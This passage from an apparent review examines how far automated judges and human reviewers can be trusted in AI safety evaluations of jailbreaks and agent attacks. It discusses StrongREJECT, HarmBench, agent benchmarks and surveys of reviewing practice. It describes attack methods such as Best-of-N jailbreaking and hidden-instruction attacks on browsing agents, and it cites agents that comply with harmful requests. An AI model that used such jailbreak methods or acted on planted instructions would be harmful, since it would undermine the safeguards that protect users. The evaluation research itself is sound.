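- **The attack used.** Some attacks distort the output, so it no longer resembles the harmful answers on which developers trained the judge.
- **The type of harm.** Some requests are much harder to judge than others. On the 41 requests that the judges handled best, their average accuracy was 70 percent.

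To save money, the team had people label only responses that a version of the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed most plain refusals, which judges usually get right, so the figures above don't mean that judges guess at random on ordinary output. Because unflagged responses were left out, the audit also can't measure how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed.

Many of the flagged responses were false alarms. The paper reports that 1,437 were harmful and 5,205 harmless, but gives the percentages as 78 and 22. Since it also reports fewer responses at each higher rating, the counts are probably right and the percentages swapped, which would put StrongREJECT's precision on this sample at 22 percent. Even a fairly good judge can have precision this low when harmful responses are rare. If 100 of 10,000 responses are harmful, a judge that catches 90 percent of those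 and wrongly flags 3 percent of the rest will flag 90 harmful responses and 297 harmless ones, a precision of 23 percent.

More worryingly, the other four judges did only slightly better than chance at telling StrongREJECT's false alarms from its correct verdicts on the flagged responses. They should have been able to distinguish most of them if their mistakes had been unrelated to StrongREJECT's. On some requests they were nearly unanimous and still disagreed with the human labels, so a vote among more judges of this kind would not solve the problem.

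A judge's published accuracy on one sample is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. All three audits tested the HarmBench classifier, which agreed with people on 90 percent of Gao's responses and 97 percent of Wan and colleagues', but on only about half of those in the *Coin Flip* sample. It reached 97 percent despite missing 21 of the 48 successes, because nearly all the other responses were failures that it correctly rejected.

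### How the choice of judge can reverse a ranking

An automated judge whose error rates differ between two models can make the less safe one appear safer. Such a judge can therefore mislead even the many evaluators who only want to know which model is safer.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example from an earlier study of a jailbreak, in which two automated judges ranked the same models differently. A judge based on fixed rules put the attack's success rate at 24 percent on Claude Haiku and 40 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made Haiku look safer. A judge based on ChatGPT reversed the ranking, with rates of 64 percent on Haiku and 36 percent on Sonnet. Without human labels, the example can't show which judge was closer to the truth. Both models are now old, and neither ranking is evidence about Anthropic's current models.

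The human labels in Wan and colleagues' study show why two automated judges ranked Llama-2 and Llama-3 in opposite orders. By those labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2 percent of requests to Llama-2 and 5.0 percent of requests to Llama-3, a difference that could easily be chance. The HarmBench classifier reported 4.4 and 1.9 percent, which makes Llama-3 look safer. It caught 17 of the 22 successes against Llama-2 but only 10 of the 26 against Llama-3, mostly because it missed answers to requests for fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation reported 3.5 and 7.7 percent, which makes Llama-3 look less safe. It flagged dozens of Llama-3's refusals, mostly because they mentioned the bombs or weapons that the model was declining to discuss. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only the incorrect Moderation result was statistically significant.

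The measured success rate also depends on the cutoff chosen on a rating scale. One of the GPT-4o judges rated responses from 1 to 5. The attack succeeded 4.6 percent of the time if a rating of 3 or more counts as a success, but 1.3 percent if only a 5 counts, as in some published work. Changing the cutoff can also reverse a ranking. For example, a judge might rate 100 responses from each of two models, giving the first model ten 3s and one 5, and the second five 5s and no 3s or 4s. The first model would look more vulnerable with a cutoff of 3 (11 percent to 5), and the second with a cutoff of 5 (5 percent to 1).

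A judge's errors can also distort rankings of attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examines an attack called Best-of-N, which sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of the responses. With so many attempts, even a judge that rarely raises false alarms will probably raise one. In the paper's main example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of any attack according to the judge, but the lowest after the team adjusted for the judge's precision.

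A judge can also get the direction of a change right but its size badly wrong. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tests whether AI agents behave less safely when they can draw on memories of earlier work. A person checked the verdicts of a judge based on Claude Sonnet 3.5 on 855 pairs of responses, each with one response written without memory and one written with it. The judge agreed with the person about 87 percent of the time, which many papers would report as a successful validation, but it overstated the effect of memory. Memory raised the share of unsafe responses by 11 points according to the human labels (from 9.7 to 20.7 percent) and by 20 points according to the judge's verdicts (from 13.3 to 33.6 percent). Among the responses written with memory, the judge wrongly flagged 112 as unsafe and missed only two that were unsafe.

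### Do clear criteria solve the problem?

Defenders of automated judging can reply that these failures come from vague instructions and that a judge with clear criteria does well. Vague definitions are common. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers that test models by attacking them and found that five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses, one of 400 and one of 330. Five of the six need a general-purpose language model, and Mu gave them all the same one, so differences between those five came mainly from their instructions and procedures. JADES, which breaks the harmful request into sub-questions, scores the response on each and weights the scores, performed best. It matched the human labels on 92.3 percent of the first set and 95.2 percent of the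 second. StrongREJECT came second, with 89.5 and 93.0 percent. A judge from the benchmark JailbreakBench, which gives a single overall verdict, matched 85.5 percent of the labels in the second set, and more than a third of the successes it reported in that set were false positives. The team behind JADES also built the first dataset, which may have favoured it, but JADES also performed best on the second, which came from the team behind a rival judge.

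More recent models agree closely with people when both use the same rubric. For *SciIntBench* (2026), three people and two AI judges applied the same rules to about 1,000 responses. Against the majority human label, GPT-5.5 had a kappa of 0.857 and Claude Opus 4.7 had 0.868, both higher than any scorer in Wan and colleagues' comparison. However, the requests concerned breaches of research integrity, and judging whether a model helped someone fabricate data may be easier than judging whether it helped someone break into a network. Both judges returned a valid verdict on 20,548 of the 21,600 responses in the full set. On those, they agreed with each other even more closely, with a kappa of 0.942. The samples differ, but the gap suggests that the judges share some of their errors, as the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* did.

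Clear criteria don't guarantee that a judge will agree with human labels, though. Another judge in Mu's comparison, from the benchmark JailbreakRadar, applies three explicit criteria yet agreed with people noticeably less often than JADES or StrongREJECT did. One criterion accepts a response that merely expresses willingness to provide the information, but a labeller looking for harmful content would reject many such responses.

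Wan and colleagues' results are mixed on whether stating criteria in the prompt improves an automated judge. With a yes-or-no question, the judge made 17 errors with criteria and 22 without. With a rating scale, criteria raised kappa from 0.65 to 0.71 but made the reported success rate less accurate. The judge without criteria missed 16 successes and raised 16 false alarms, which cancelled out, so it reported the same 4.6 percent success rate as the human labels. The judge with criteria missed only 7 successes but raised 24 false alarms, and reported 6.2 percent. The prompts also differed in other ways, including the length of the scale, so neither comparison isolates the effect of criteria.

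An automated judge's accuracy still depends on the language model it uses. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) tests a plain judge and a more structured method on StrongREJECT's human-labelled responses, each with several language models. It reports F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. The structured method did much better than the plain judge, scoring between 0.61 and 0.69, depending on the model, compared with 0.07 to 0.58. On HarmBench's labels, the structured method scored between 0.54 and 0.79, while a simple check of how the response begins scored 0.74, so with a poor choice of model the structured method could do worse than the simple check.

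*A Coin Flip for Safety* is the hardest evidence for defenders of automated judges to explain. Mazeika and colleagues had trained the HarmBench classifier on written criteria, and the labellers in the audit followed a similar standard, yet the classifier did little better than chance and sometimes worse, so vague criteria can't fully explain the result. But the audit didn't include JADES or a leading general-purpose model with a detailed rubric. The audit team has published its data, so someone could test both on the same responses without paying for new labels. Until someone does, there is good evidence that a judge with clear criteria does well on mixed samples, but little evidence that it does well on responses another judge has already flagged.

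### Fallible labels, single responses and older models

When the judge and a person disagree, all these experiments count it as the judge's mistake, although the person may be wrong. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts labelled 700 responses and agreed with each other on 93.4 percent. Both agreed more often with an AI judge based on DeepSeek-v3, at 97.1 and 94.9 percent. Once a judge agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other, closer agreement with one person's labels may only reflect that person's habits.

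Human labels are also less reliable when the labeller doesn't know the subject. Wan and colleagues point out that someone with programming experience can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. Souly and colleagues largely avoided this problem by choosing requests that anyone with internet access could answer well within an hour. That made the responses easier to rate, but excluded the specialised requests for which security evaluators most need a reliable judge.

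HarmBench and *A Coin Flip for Safety* avoid the difficulty in another way, by counting an attempt as a success whether or not it would work. This is a sensible way to measure willingness, because it separates a model's safeguards from its skill. But even if a judge matched these labels perfectly, a security team might not learn from it whether a response would have helped an attacker. Most requests in these datasets also don't concern hacking. Cybercrime is one of seven categories in HarmBench, alongside others such as harassment and copyright.

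The responses also come mostly from older models. Wan and colleagues attacked Llama 2 and Llama 3, and Mu's two datasets contain responses from models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses somewhat newer models but leaves out commercial ones, partly because developers often suspend accounts that submit harmful requests. Judges' accuracy varied between models within that audit, so its figures may be too pessimistic or too optimistic for current systems.

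Nearly all of the labelled items are single responses that a person can read in a minute or two. To label an agent's run, a person may have to follow a long series of actions and decide whether the last one did any damage. The audit of ExploitGym's judges used human labels for 58 runs. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark of hidden-instruction attacks on web-browsing agents, used them for 1,584, half of its main set. The researchers and student volunteers discussed every run they disagreed on until they reached a consensus. Partial progress towards the attacker's goal counted as a failed attack unless the agent completed a harmful action. The automated judge agreed with the consensus on attack success in 90.66 percent of runs, which leaves about 148 disagreements. The benchmark reports only the percentage, so readers can't tell whether those disagreements made the agents look more or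 less vulnerable than they were.

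## How far human reviewers agree with each other

An automated judge's agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other. In *Who Pays the Price?*, the judge matched the human verdict on about 91 percent of runs, but the reviewers had reached that verdict by discussing every run they disagreed on. The judge is about as dependable as another person if two reviewers working separately would also have agreed on 91 percent of runs, but much less dependable if they would have agreed on 99 percent.

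### What three agent benchmarks measured

*LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) made the most direct measurement of agreement between reviewers. The benchmark tests whether agents that operate a computer through tools plan long tasks safely, both for honest users who give vague instructions and for users who try to steer the agent into doing harm. A judge based on DeepSeek-R1 reads each transcript and applies a criterion written for that case. To check the judge, two annotators from the project, both with backgrounds in agent safety, labelled 216 transcripts as safe, unsafe or failed for technical reasons. Neither saw the judge's verdict or the other's label. They agreed on 210 transcripts (97.2 percent). Chen and colleagues compared the judge with the annotators on only those 210, and it gave the same label on 202 (96.2 percent).

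*AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared human reviewers with an answer key instead of with each other. The paper presents a method that improves a judge by showing it similar past cases with worked reasoning. For the human comparison, experts in AI safety and security labelled 300 short records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, 50 from each of six datasets. They could not discuss cases, change submitted answers, search the web or consult a language model. The answer key used the labels that came with one dataset, R-Judge. For the other five, a separate group of five experts had produced the labels and could discuss difficult cases.

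| Dataset | Experts' average accuracy (%) | Accuracy of judge with AgentAuditor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 95.7 | 96.1 |
| AgentHarm | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| ASSEBench-Security | 94.3 | 93.2 |
| AgentSecurityBench | 96.7 | 93.3 |
| ASSEBench-Safety | 94.0 | 90.9 |
| AgentSafetyBench | 93.3 | 89.1 |

Luo and colleagues say the judge reached human-level accuracy. That is fair for the first three datasets, but on the other three the judge trails the experts by three to four points. The two columns also cover different samples, since the experts judged 50 records per dataset while the judge's figures match its results on the full datasets.

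The number of experts is also uncertain. The description of the study gives five, but a figure caption gives six, and only six fits the reported averages. Five people judging 50 records each would make 250 judgements, so their average accuracy would have to be a multiple of 0.4 percent. The average reported for R-Judge, 95.67 percent, is not a multiple of 0.4 percent.

These accuracies set a lower limit on how often the experts agreed with each other. Over all six datasets, they matched the key about 95.6 percent of the time. Whenever two people give different safe-or-unsafe labels, one of them must differ from the key, so two experts with that accuracy disagree on at most 8.8 percent of records. They therefore agree on between 91 and 100 percent of records, and the figure would be near the top of that range if they got the same hard records wrong.

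The third benchmark, *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), had only one human grader, so it can't show how far experts agree with each other. It tests whether agents can investigate a computer after a break-in and plan the clean-up. Three AI judges from different developers grade each agent's reports against a list of checkpoints, with 0 to 3 points for finding a problem and 0 to 2 for the plan to fix it. A security expert who had not seen the judges' scores graded ten agent runs on each of 60 checkpoints. The expert's and the judges' scores had a kappa of 0.94 and were within one point of each other on 98 percent of checkpoints.

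Both figures are easier to achieve than they look. On a scale from 0 to 2, a grader who gave every plan a 1 would always be within one point. The quadratic-weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a one-point difference on the 0-to-3 scale counts a ninth as much as a three-point difference. Suppose two graders score 100 items on that scale, both use the four scores equally often, and they differ by one point on 28 items. Their ordinary kappa is 0.63, but their weighted kappa is 0.89. Similarly, any two of SecRespond's judges gave identical scores on only 72 to 75 percent of checkpoints. A weighted kappa is still a reasonable choice for ranking agents by their total scores, because small differences matter little there. It is less informative about whether a judge can tell if one particular backdoor has been found.

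### Security comments that models could not code

*LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (Camporese, Massacci and Gong, 2026), a software engineering study, found much weaker agreement between models and people. It used 263 comments by people who had looked for vulnerabilities in code. Four human annotators had marked which labels applied to each comment, and the study tested nine of these labels. Some look simple, such as whether the comment mentions a line number, while others need more knowledge, such as whether it describes a possible exploit.

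The researchers then replaced one annotator at a time with one of four leading models. They gave the models the names of the codes, then added definitions, and finally added examples, including comments on which the annotators had disagreed. The models also received the other annotators' labels, and in the last stage they labeled only the comments on which people agreed. Even so, their raw accuracy of over 75 percent fell to about half that after correction for chance. Only adding the definitions markedly improved the results, and not for every code. Camporese and colleagues conclude that the models can't reliably replace a human annotator on this task, though they want tests with more models and more kinds of annotation.

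The comparison favored the human annotators in one respect. A second annotator reviewed each person's labels and marked agreement or conflict. Because this reviewer could see the first person's answers, they may have let doubtful labels stand. The researchers compared the models' labels with human labels that already existed. This difference in procedure may explain part of the gap between people and models, but it is unlikely to explain why accuracy falls by half.

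The result from Camporese and colleagues is consistent with the high figures from LPS-Bench and SecRespond because the tasks differ. Some of the comments in their study are only a few words long (one reads "Address."), so the annotator has to guess what the writer meant. The agent benchmarks give a judge much more evidence and a criterion that describes what to look for in each case. A security team that wants a model to sort free-text remarks, such as reviewers' notes on why an attack failed, has a task closer to the one Camporese and colleagues studied.

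### What makes agreement look higher

People who build a benchmark usually share an unwritten understanding of it. The two LPS-Bench annotators worked on the project, as did the two authors who checked ExploitGym's judges, so their agreement partly reflects what colleagues had already told each other. An outsider with only the rubric might agree with them less often. Luo and colleagues avoided this by recruiting reviewers who had not worked on the dataset, although they trained the reviewers and showed them ten reference examples. The reviewers needed only three months of research experience in the safety or security of language models, far less than a professional would need to judge whether an unfamiliar exploit works.

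Leaving out disputed items removes the cases that are most likely to be hard for the judge as well. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that their judge is consistent with unambiguous human judgements. The reviewers' 97.2 percent agreement and the judge's 96.2 percent aren't comparable, because the judge's figure excludes the six disputed transcripts. When two reviewers give a transcript different labels, the judge can match at most one of them. With those six transcripts restored, the judge's average agreement with an individual reviewer is between 93.5 and 94.9 percent. The judge therefore differs from a typical reviewer on 11 to 14 of the 216 transcripts, while the reviewers differ from each other on six.

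Easy cases raise agreement too. The experts in Luo and colleagues' study came closest to the answer key on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents go along with harmful requests, and did worst on AgentSafetyBench, which has more complex and ambiguous cases. All the records were fairly short. In ASSEBench, the collection that Luo and colleagues built, even the categories with the longest records average fewer than 600 tokens, or roughly a page of text. The transcript of a long hacking attempt can be many times that length, which gives reviewers far more chances to overlook the step that matters.

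In LPS-Bench, the name of the model alone would have been a strong clue to the judge's verdict. In the main results, the judge rated Claude 4.5 Sonnet safe about 79 percent of the time, DeepSeek-V3.2 about 15 percent and Qwen3-8B about 6 percent, averaged across the nine types of risk and excluding technical failures. The audit drew equally on these three models, so someone who labelled every Claude transcript safe and all the others unsafe, without reading any of them, would match the judge about 86 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues hid the judge's verdicts and explanations from the annotators but don't mention hiding which model had produced a transcript. The annotators' 97.2 percent agreement was still far better than such guessing, and corresponds to a kappa of about 0.94 if about a third of the sample was safe, as those rates imply.

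Small samples make it more likely that agreement will look high by chance, though they don't raise it on average, and teams have more reason to publish a high figure than a low one. The audit's six disagreements in 216 transcripts are compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 1 to 6 percent. With 24 transcripts for each type of risk, the audit can't show whether reviewers find some types much harder than others. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, a single record changes a reviewer's accuracy on a dataset by two percentage points, which is more than the gap between people and the judge on ASSEBench-Security. SecRespond's expert made 600 gradings, but ten gradings of the same checkpoint are not independent tests, because if the expert and the judges misread the checkpoint in the same way, they can agree on it all ten times.

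A reviewer who sees a machine's answer first may also be drawn towards it. *Is it my preference?* (Bu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that wrongly record another person's preference as their user's. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, proposes whose preference each one is, and a second, GPT-5.6-Sol, confirms or revises that answer. People then settle disagreements and ambiguous cases. This saves much labour, but nobody checks a case on which both models confidently make the same mistake. If the models disagreed on 10 of 100 cases and confidently made the same mistake on another five, people could settle all ten correctly and the five would still be wrong. Grading either model against these labels would then count its five errors as correct answers.

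It is safer to have people label a random sample, including cases where the models agree, before they see any machine's answer. The team can still use the two models to sort the rest, and can use the sample to estimate how many errors were missed because both models made them.

### Mistakes, vague rules and different views of harm

Reviewers can disagree because one of them made a mistake, because the rubric is unclear, or because they hold different views of what counts as harm. An agreement figure does not distinguish between these causes, although they call for different remedies.

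Discussion works well for correcting mistakes, since a reviewer who overlooked one command in a long transcript will usually accept the correction once a colleague points it out. But it only catches mistakes that cause a disagreement. If two reviewers each miss a tenth of successful attacks and their oversights are unrelated, both will miss about one successful attack in a hundred, and they won't discuss it because they agree. In practice the share is probably higher, because a well-hidden step is hard for everyone to spot.

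When the rubric is vague, settling one case doesn't help with the next unless someone also rewrites the rule. The annotators in Camporese and colleagues' study began with short names for the codes, agreed on definitions after a first round of labelling, and collected disputed comments as examples. They also went back over their earlier labels. Otherwise, the dataset would have contained labels made under two different rules. Camporese and colleagues mention that annotators tend to stop and call a meeting when they have too many doubtful cases, which is a useful sign that the rule needs work.

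LPS-Bench reduces vagueness by giving every case its own criterion. In one case, a user asks an agent to book theatre tickets for "the product leads" with the office login. The criterion requires the agent to notice, before it tries to book, that it has no list of names and that there are several office accounts. A reviewer can check that without deciding what "unsafe" means in general. These specific criteria probably explain much of the high agreement. However, the reviewers agree on whether the agent met the criterion, and people may still dispute the criterion itself. For example, one of the benchmark's nine types of safety risk is inefficient planning that wastes resources. Someone could accept two reviewers' shared finding that an agent wasted money but deny that this was a safety failure.

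Luo and colleagues measured how much such differences matter. Their annotators flagged borderline records in ASSEBench-Safety and later relabelled them under two standards. The strict standard counts a record as unsafe if the agent's behaviour could lead to harm on any plausible interpretation. The lenient standard counts it as unsafe only if the record itself plainly shows serious harm, a malicious aim or a broken safety rule. In one example, a user wants to get around a filter that blocks links to pirated films. The agent refuses to supply links but explains what VPNs and the Tor browser do. The record is unsafe under the strict standard and safe under the lenient one.

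Of the same 1,476 records, 835 (57 percent) are unsafe under the strict standard and 575 (39 percent) under the lenient one. If one reviewer applied the strict standard and another the lenient one, both without error, they would therefore agree on at most 82 percent of the records, with a kappa of about 0.66. More careful reading wouldn't bring them closer, because their disagreement comes from the standards, but someone who saw only that kappa might conclude that they were careless and needed training.

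The choice of standard also affects which judge scores higher. Luo and colleagues tested several models as judges without AgentAuditor, including the now outdated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. Claude was more accurate against the strict labels, at 83.5 percent to GPT-4.1's 78.2, but GPT-4.1 was more accurate against the lenient labels, at 90.0 percent to Claude's 74.1. Claude was more inclined to call a record unsafe, which raises accuracy under the strict standard, so neither result shows that one model reads transcripts more carefully.

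For disagreements of this sort, adjudication produces a single label without resolving the disagreement. The more senior or more stubborn reviewer may prevail, and the finished dataset won't record the dispute. Publishing labels under both standards, as Luo and colleagues did, is more informative. A developer deciding whether to release an agent with access to customers' accounts may want the strict figure, while a team worried about false alarms may prefer the lenient one.

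In a few disputes, the transcript doesn't contain the answer. Some of the records that Luo and colleagues' annotators flagged as borderline end before showing the result of a risky action. Discussion can't supply the missing result, so evaluators have to rerun the test or let reviewers answer "can't tell".

Evaluators can often find the cause of a disagreement by having each reviewer write down, before any discussion, which action decided the label and which rule it broke. If one reviewer cites an action that the other never mentions, the other probably overlooked it. If both cite the same action but read the rule differently, the rubric needs rewriting. If they also read the rule the same way, but one thinks it is too strict or too lenient, they disagree about harm. The notes take time, but evaluators need them only for disputed cases and a small sample of the others.

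### When is a judge "human-level"?

Developers of automated judges often call a judge human-level when it agrees with people as much as people agree with each other. This is a sensible minimum, since a judge can't fairly be expected to match one reviewer more closely than another reviewer can. But the standard is lower when reviewers agree less, and on some subjects they agree very little.

Careful people can give very different scores on a question such as whether a chatbot supports its users' control over their own lives. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), a paper from outside security, examines this question. Four AI models scored the chatbots' answers, and 468 people scored some of the same answers in a preregistered study. The rubric takes points off a chatbot that agrees to become a user's romantic partner, for instance. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge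 that some people would see nothing wrong with that, and that no definition of agency will match everyone's intuitions.

An automated judge can agree with people better than they agree with each other without being more accurate than any of them. Suppose each person's score combines a shared view with a personal element that varies independently between people, and the shared view accounts for 36 percent of the variation in scores. Two people's scores will then have a correlation of 0.36, while a judge that reproduced the shared view exactly would have a correlation of √0.36 = 0.6 with each person. It would look better than human even though it only reproduced the average opinion. A judge whose correlation with each person was only 0.36 would still pass the usual test of agreeing with people as well as they agree with each other, but it would track the shared view no better than one randomly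 chosen person does. That might be good enough if the people were experienced security engineers, but it would be of little use if they were guessing.

Equal agreement rates can also hide different kinds of error. If ten of 100 attacks succeed, a human reviewer who misses three successes and wrongly counts three failures as successes still reports a 10 percent success rate. An automated judge that catches all ten successes but adds six false positives reports 16 percent, although both are right on 94 attacks. A second and third person would probably make different mistakes, so a majority vote among people would remove many of them, whereas running the same judge three times would mostly repeat its errors. This mattered in *Remembering More, Risking More*, where the judge agreed with a person about 87 percent of the time but nearly doubled the measured effect of memory.

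AgentAuditor avoids part of the problem because it scores people and the judge against the same key, which the experts being tested had not helped to write. But the judge had more help than the experts, who had ten reference examples in total. For each new record, the judge received the three most relevant examples from a stock drawn from the same dataset, each with its correct label and an explanation that the model had written after being given the label. The judge could therefore learn the labelling habits of whoever made the key, including how they treated borderline cases.

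Luo and colleagues also ran a test that removes most of this advantage, in which the judge drew its examples from R-Judge but was scored on ASSEBench. Its accuracy fell from 90.9 to 86.1 percent on the safety records and from 93.2 to 85.1 percent on the security records. That is still far better than the same model without examples (67.8 and 72.3 percent), but eight to nine points below the experts' averages of 94.0 and 94.3. An evaluator with a new kind of test and no labelled examples of it can expect accuracy closer to the 86.1 and 85.1 percent seen here.

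## What surveys and interviews show about missing human review

The agreement figures so far come from teams that had people check the scoring and published the result, so they don't measure how often other teams skip this step. Nobody seems to have systematically counted how many AI security benchmarks include human review. The nearest evidence comes from interviews and surveys of neighbouring fields, and it concerns three gaps: papers with no human review, papers that mention a review without describing it, and reviewers who lack the expertise to judge the material. Missing reviews take more work to fix than unreported ones, which only need a paragraph describing what was done.

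### Scores that nobody checked

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a count of missing human review in security research. It reviews 72 papers that relied on large language models, all from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. A little over half study the security or safety of the models themselves, and the rest use models for tasks such as finding vulnerabilities. The reviewers checked for nine flaws, including the use of a language model to label data or judge outputs without validating the labels. They found this flaw throughout eight papers, in parts of six more, and probably in one other, for a total of 15 (21 percent). The paper prints 15.3 percent beside the first eight, which would mean eleven papers. However, it also reports that nine of the affected papers, or 60 percent, discussed the problem, which matches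 the total of 15.

The share is probably higher among papers that used AI-generated labels, since some of the 72 had none to check. For the same reason, the other 57 papers didn't necessarily have human reviewers. Two people assessed each paper independently before discussing it, and their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.55 across the nine flaws, so a different team might have classified a few papers differently. The sample also ends in 2024, before most of the agent benchmarks described earlier appeared.

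Authors discussed unvalidated labels more often than any of the other eight flaws, though they discussed only 16 percent of cases across all nine. Many evidently knew that their labels needed checking but published without checking them, which suggests that cost explains the missing review more than ignorance does.

Interviews support this explanation. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who had created or reused datasets for red teaming, which here means sending a model prompts designed to make it respond harmfully. The researchers invited 76 people, starting with those whose work had the most downloads, GitHub stars and citations, so the sample leans towards influential datasets. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students, all had a background in computer science, and three worked in industry. The recruitment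 criteria excluded work on security exploits and code generation, so the interviews are informative about jailbreaks and other harmful requests but not about tests of hacking ability.

Eight of the 22 participants reported some human evaluation, but the amount of work varied widely. One sampled outputs to get a feeling for how the model behaved, while another paid crowd workers to check an automated classifier. Participants who relied on automated judges mostly gave scale as the reason. One had run a competition that produced more than two million chats, and another said human evaluators were hard to recruit even for the final step.

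Most participants trusted people more than automated judges, but 14 of the 22 reported no human evaluation. One said that humans have a precision that models lack. Others complained that judges can score the same prompt differently on different occasions, and that researchers rarely scrutinise a judge before relying on it. These are good reasons to check a judge, but the study didn't measure whether the participants' own reviewers were more accurate or consistent than automated judges.

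The largest survey covers AI benchmarks in general. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks from six leading AI conferences, published up to 2024.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it sets out to measure | 78.2% |
| Scores at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Uses an AI judge for at least some answers | 17.1% |
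| Uses human ratings for at least some answers | 13.0% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

These figures don't show how many benchmarks had people validate a judge, because the reviewers recorded how each benchmark scored answers, not whether anyone had checked the scorer. A team could have tested its judge on 500 human labels and still not count among the 13.0 percent, because the judge alone produced the published scores. The other 87 percent also did not necessarily lack a step they needed, since a benchmark that compares answers with a fixed key may need people mainly to check the key.

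The paper gives no share for safety or robustness either. Its nearest category, alignment, accounts for 8.1 percent of the benchmarks (about 36) and is too broad to stand in for security. The survey also misses many security evaluations because it excludes security conferences and benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

Even the 78.2 percent figure for definitions is uncertain. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and they agreed on whether a benchmark defined its subject only 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. The scoring methods they listed for each paper overlapped by 55 percent on average, so the shares for AI judges and human ratings are also rough. Bean and colleagues deserve credit for publishing these agreement rates, which many surveys leave out.

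### Reviews that papers mention but don't describe

Evidence that papers leave out details about their reviewers comes mainly from software engineering. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 104 papers from 2015 to 2025 on automating code review, in which developers inspect a change to a program before accepting it. It found that many studies reported human evaluations without stating the number of evaluators, their expertise, the rubric or how closely the evaluators agreed. Most benchmarks that used an AI judge also didn't report how well its scores matched those of human experts.

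The survey gives no figure more precise than "many", but its tables show how much the descriptions of reviewers vary. One entry lists 29 professional developers, and another lists two students. An entry for a dataset of vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs records only that human validation took place, though the survey may have left out details given in the original paper. The survey probably understates the problem, because Khan and colleagues excluded 18 papers for missing basic details such as dataset size or evaluation metrics, and papers that omit these details seem unlikely to describe their reviewers well. The survey covers code review, including some papers on security flaws, so its finding doesn't give a rate for tests of attacks on AI systems.

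Readers can't tell how strong a human check was unless they know how many outputs people read. Suppose a paper says that people checked its judge and found no errors. If they read 20 randomly chosen outputs, the judge could still be wrong on as many as 14 percent of all outputs, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, compared with 0.6 percent if they read 500.

Rubrics can lack an explanation too. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found 36 that distinguished between levels of severity. Only 14 of those justified their levels, for example by citing earlier research, an industry standard or a company's usage policy. The other 22 relied on the benchmark authors' own judgement or on labels from a language model, or gave no reason. Readers of a security paper need to know the basis for rating one finding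 "critical" and another "medium", because two teams could rate the same findings differently.

Records of human review can also be lost. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) describes a planned human check of 200 responses from a Llama model, with the automated judge's labels hidden from the annotators. An earlier draft had reported how often people and the judge agreed, but the researchers could no longer find the completed label sheets, so they withdrew the result. They also had no record of the annotators' expertise, recruitment or pay. If they had published the earlier figure, readers could not have known that the labels behind it were missing.

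Benchmark papers also tend to give incomplete descriptions of their human baselines. A human baseline is the score people get when they take the test. Taking a test is different from reviewing a model's answers, but readers need similar facts about the people involved. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and text. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of the 49 stated a time limit for the test takers.

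Published papers also leave out human review that companies keep private. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, none of whom listed security as their focus. Those in industry said they evaluated their products with internal red teaming, user logs and user feedback instead of published benchmarks. Companies rarely share these internal evaluations, so a company's silence about its reviewers is weak evidence that it has none.

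### Reviewers without security expertise

The evidence on expertise is the thinnest, because none of these surveys measures how many reviewers of security evaluations know security. The red-teaming interviews give some grounds for concern. Most participants reported no particular criterion for choosing annotators, although the paper doesn't make clear whether "most" refers to all 22 or to the eight who used human evaluation. One participant recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and worried that anonymous workers might rush. Others used students or collaborators. One described the evaluators as well educated, with graduate degrees and good English. Those qualifications would help them understand a response but not judge whether an exploit in it works.

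Expertise matters more when a paper claims that a model's answer would help an attacker than when it claims only that the model complied. One participant pointed out that a model asked how to build a bomb may reply with invented instructions that pose no danger, and another said that only professionals could judge the accuracy of instructions for making poison gas. Yet none of the 22 participants had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science.

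In security evaluations, the missing expert will often be a computer scientist from another specialty. Someone who trains language models may never have written an exploit, so a computer science degree is only a rough guide to security expertise. Among the benchmarks discussed earlier, SecRespond used a security expert, while AgentAuditor required much less expertise of its reviewers.

Recruiting experts doesn't guarantee agreement. A developer of a mental health benchmark told Li and colleagues that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to identify harm within their own field. The developer's team held several training sessions and group discussions, which were hard to schedule, and ran multiple rounds of annotation. Another developer thought that a benchmark should record such differences of opinion instead of forcing a consensus. That approach suits disagreements about severity, but not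 about whether an exploit runs, which someone can usually test.

### What a paper should report about its reviewers

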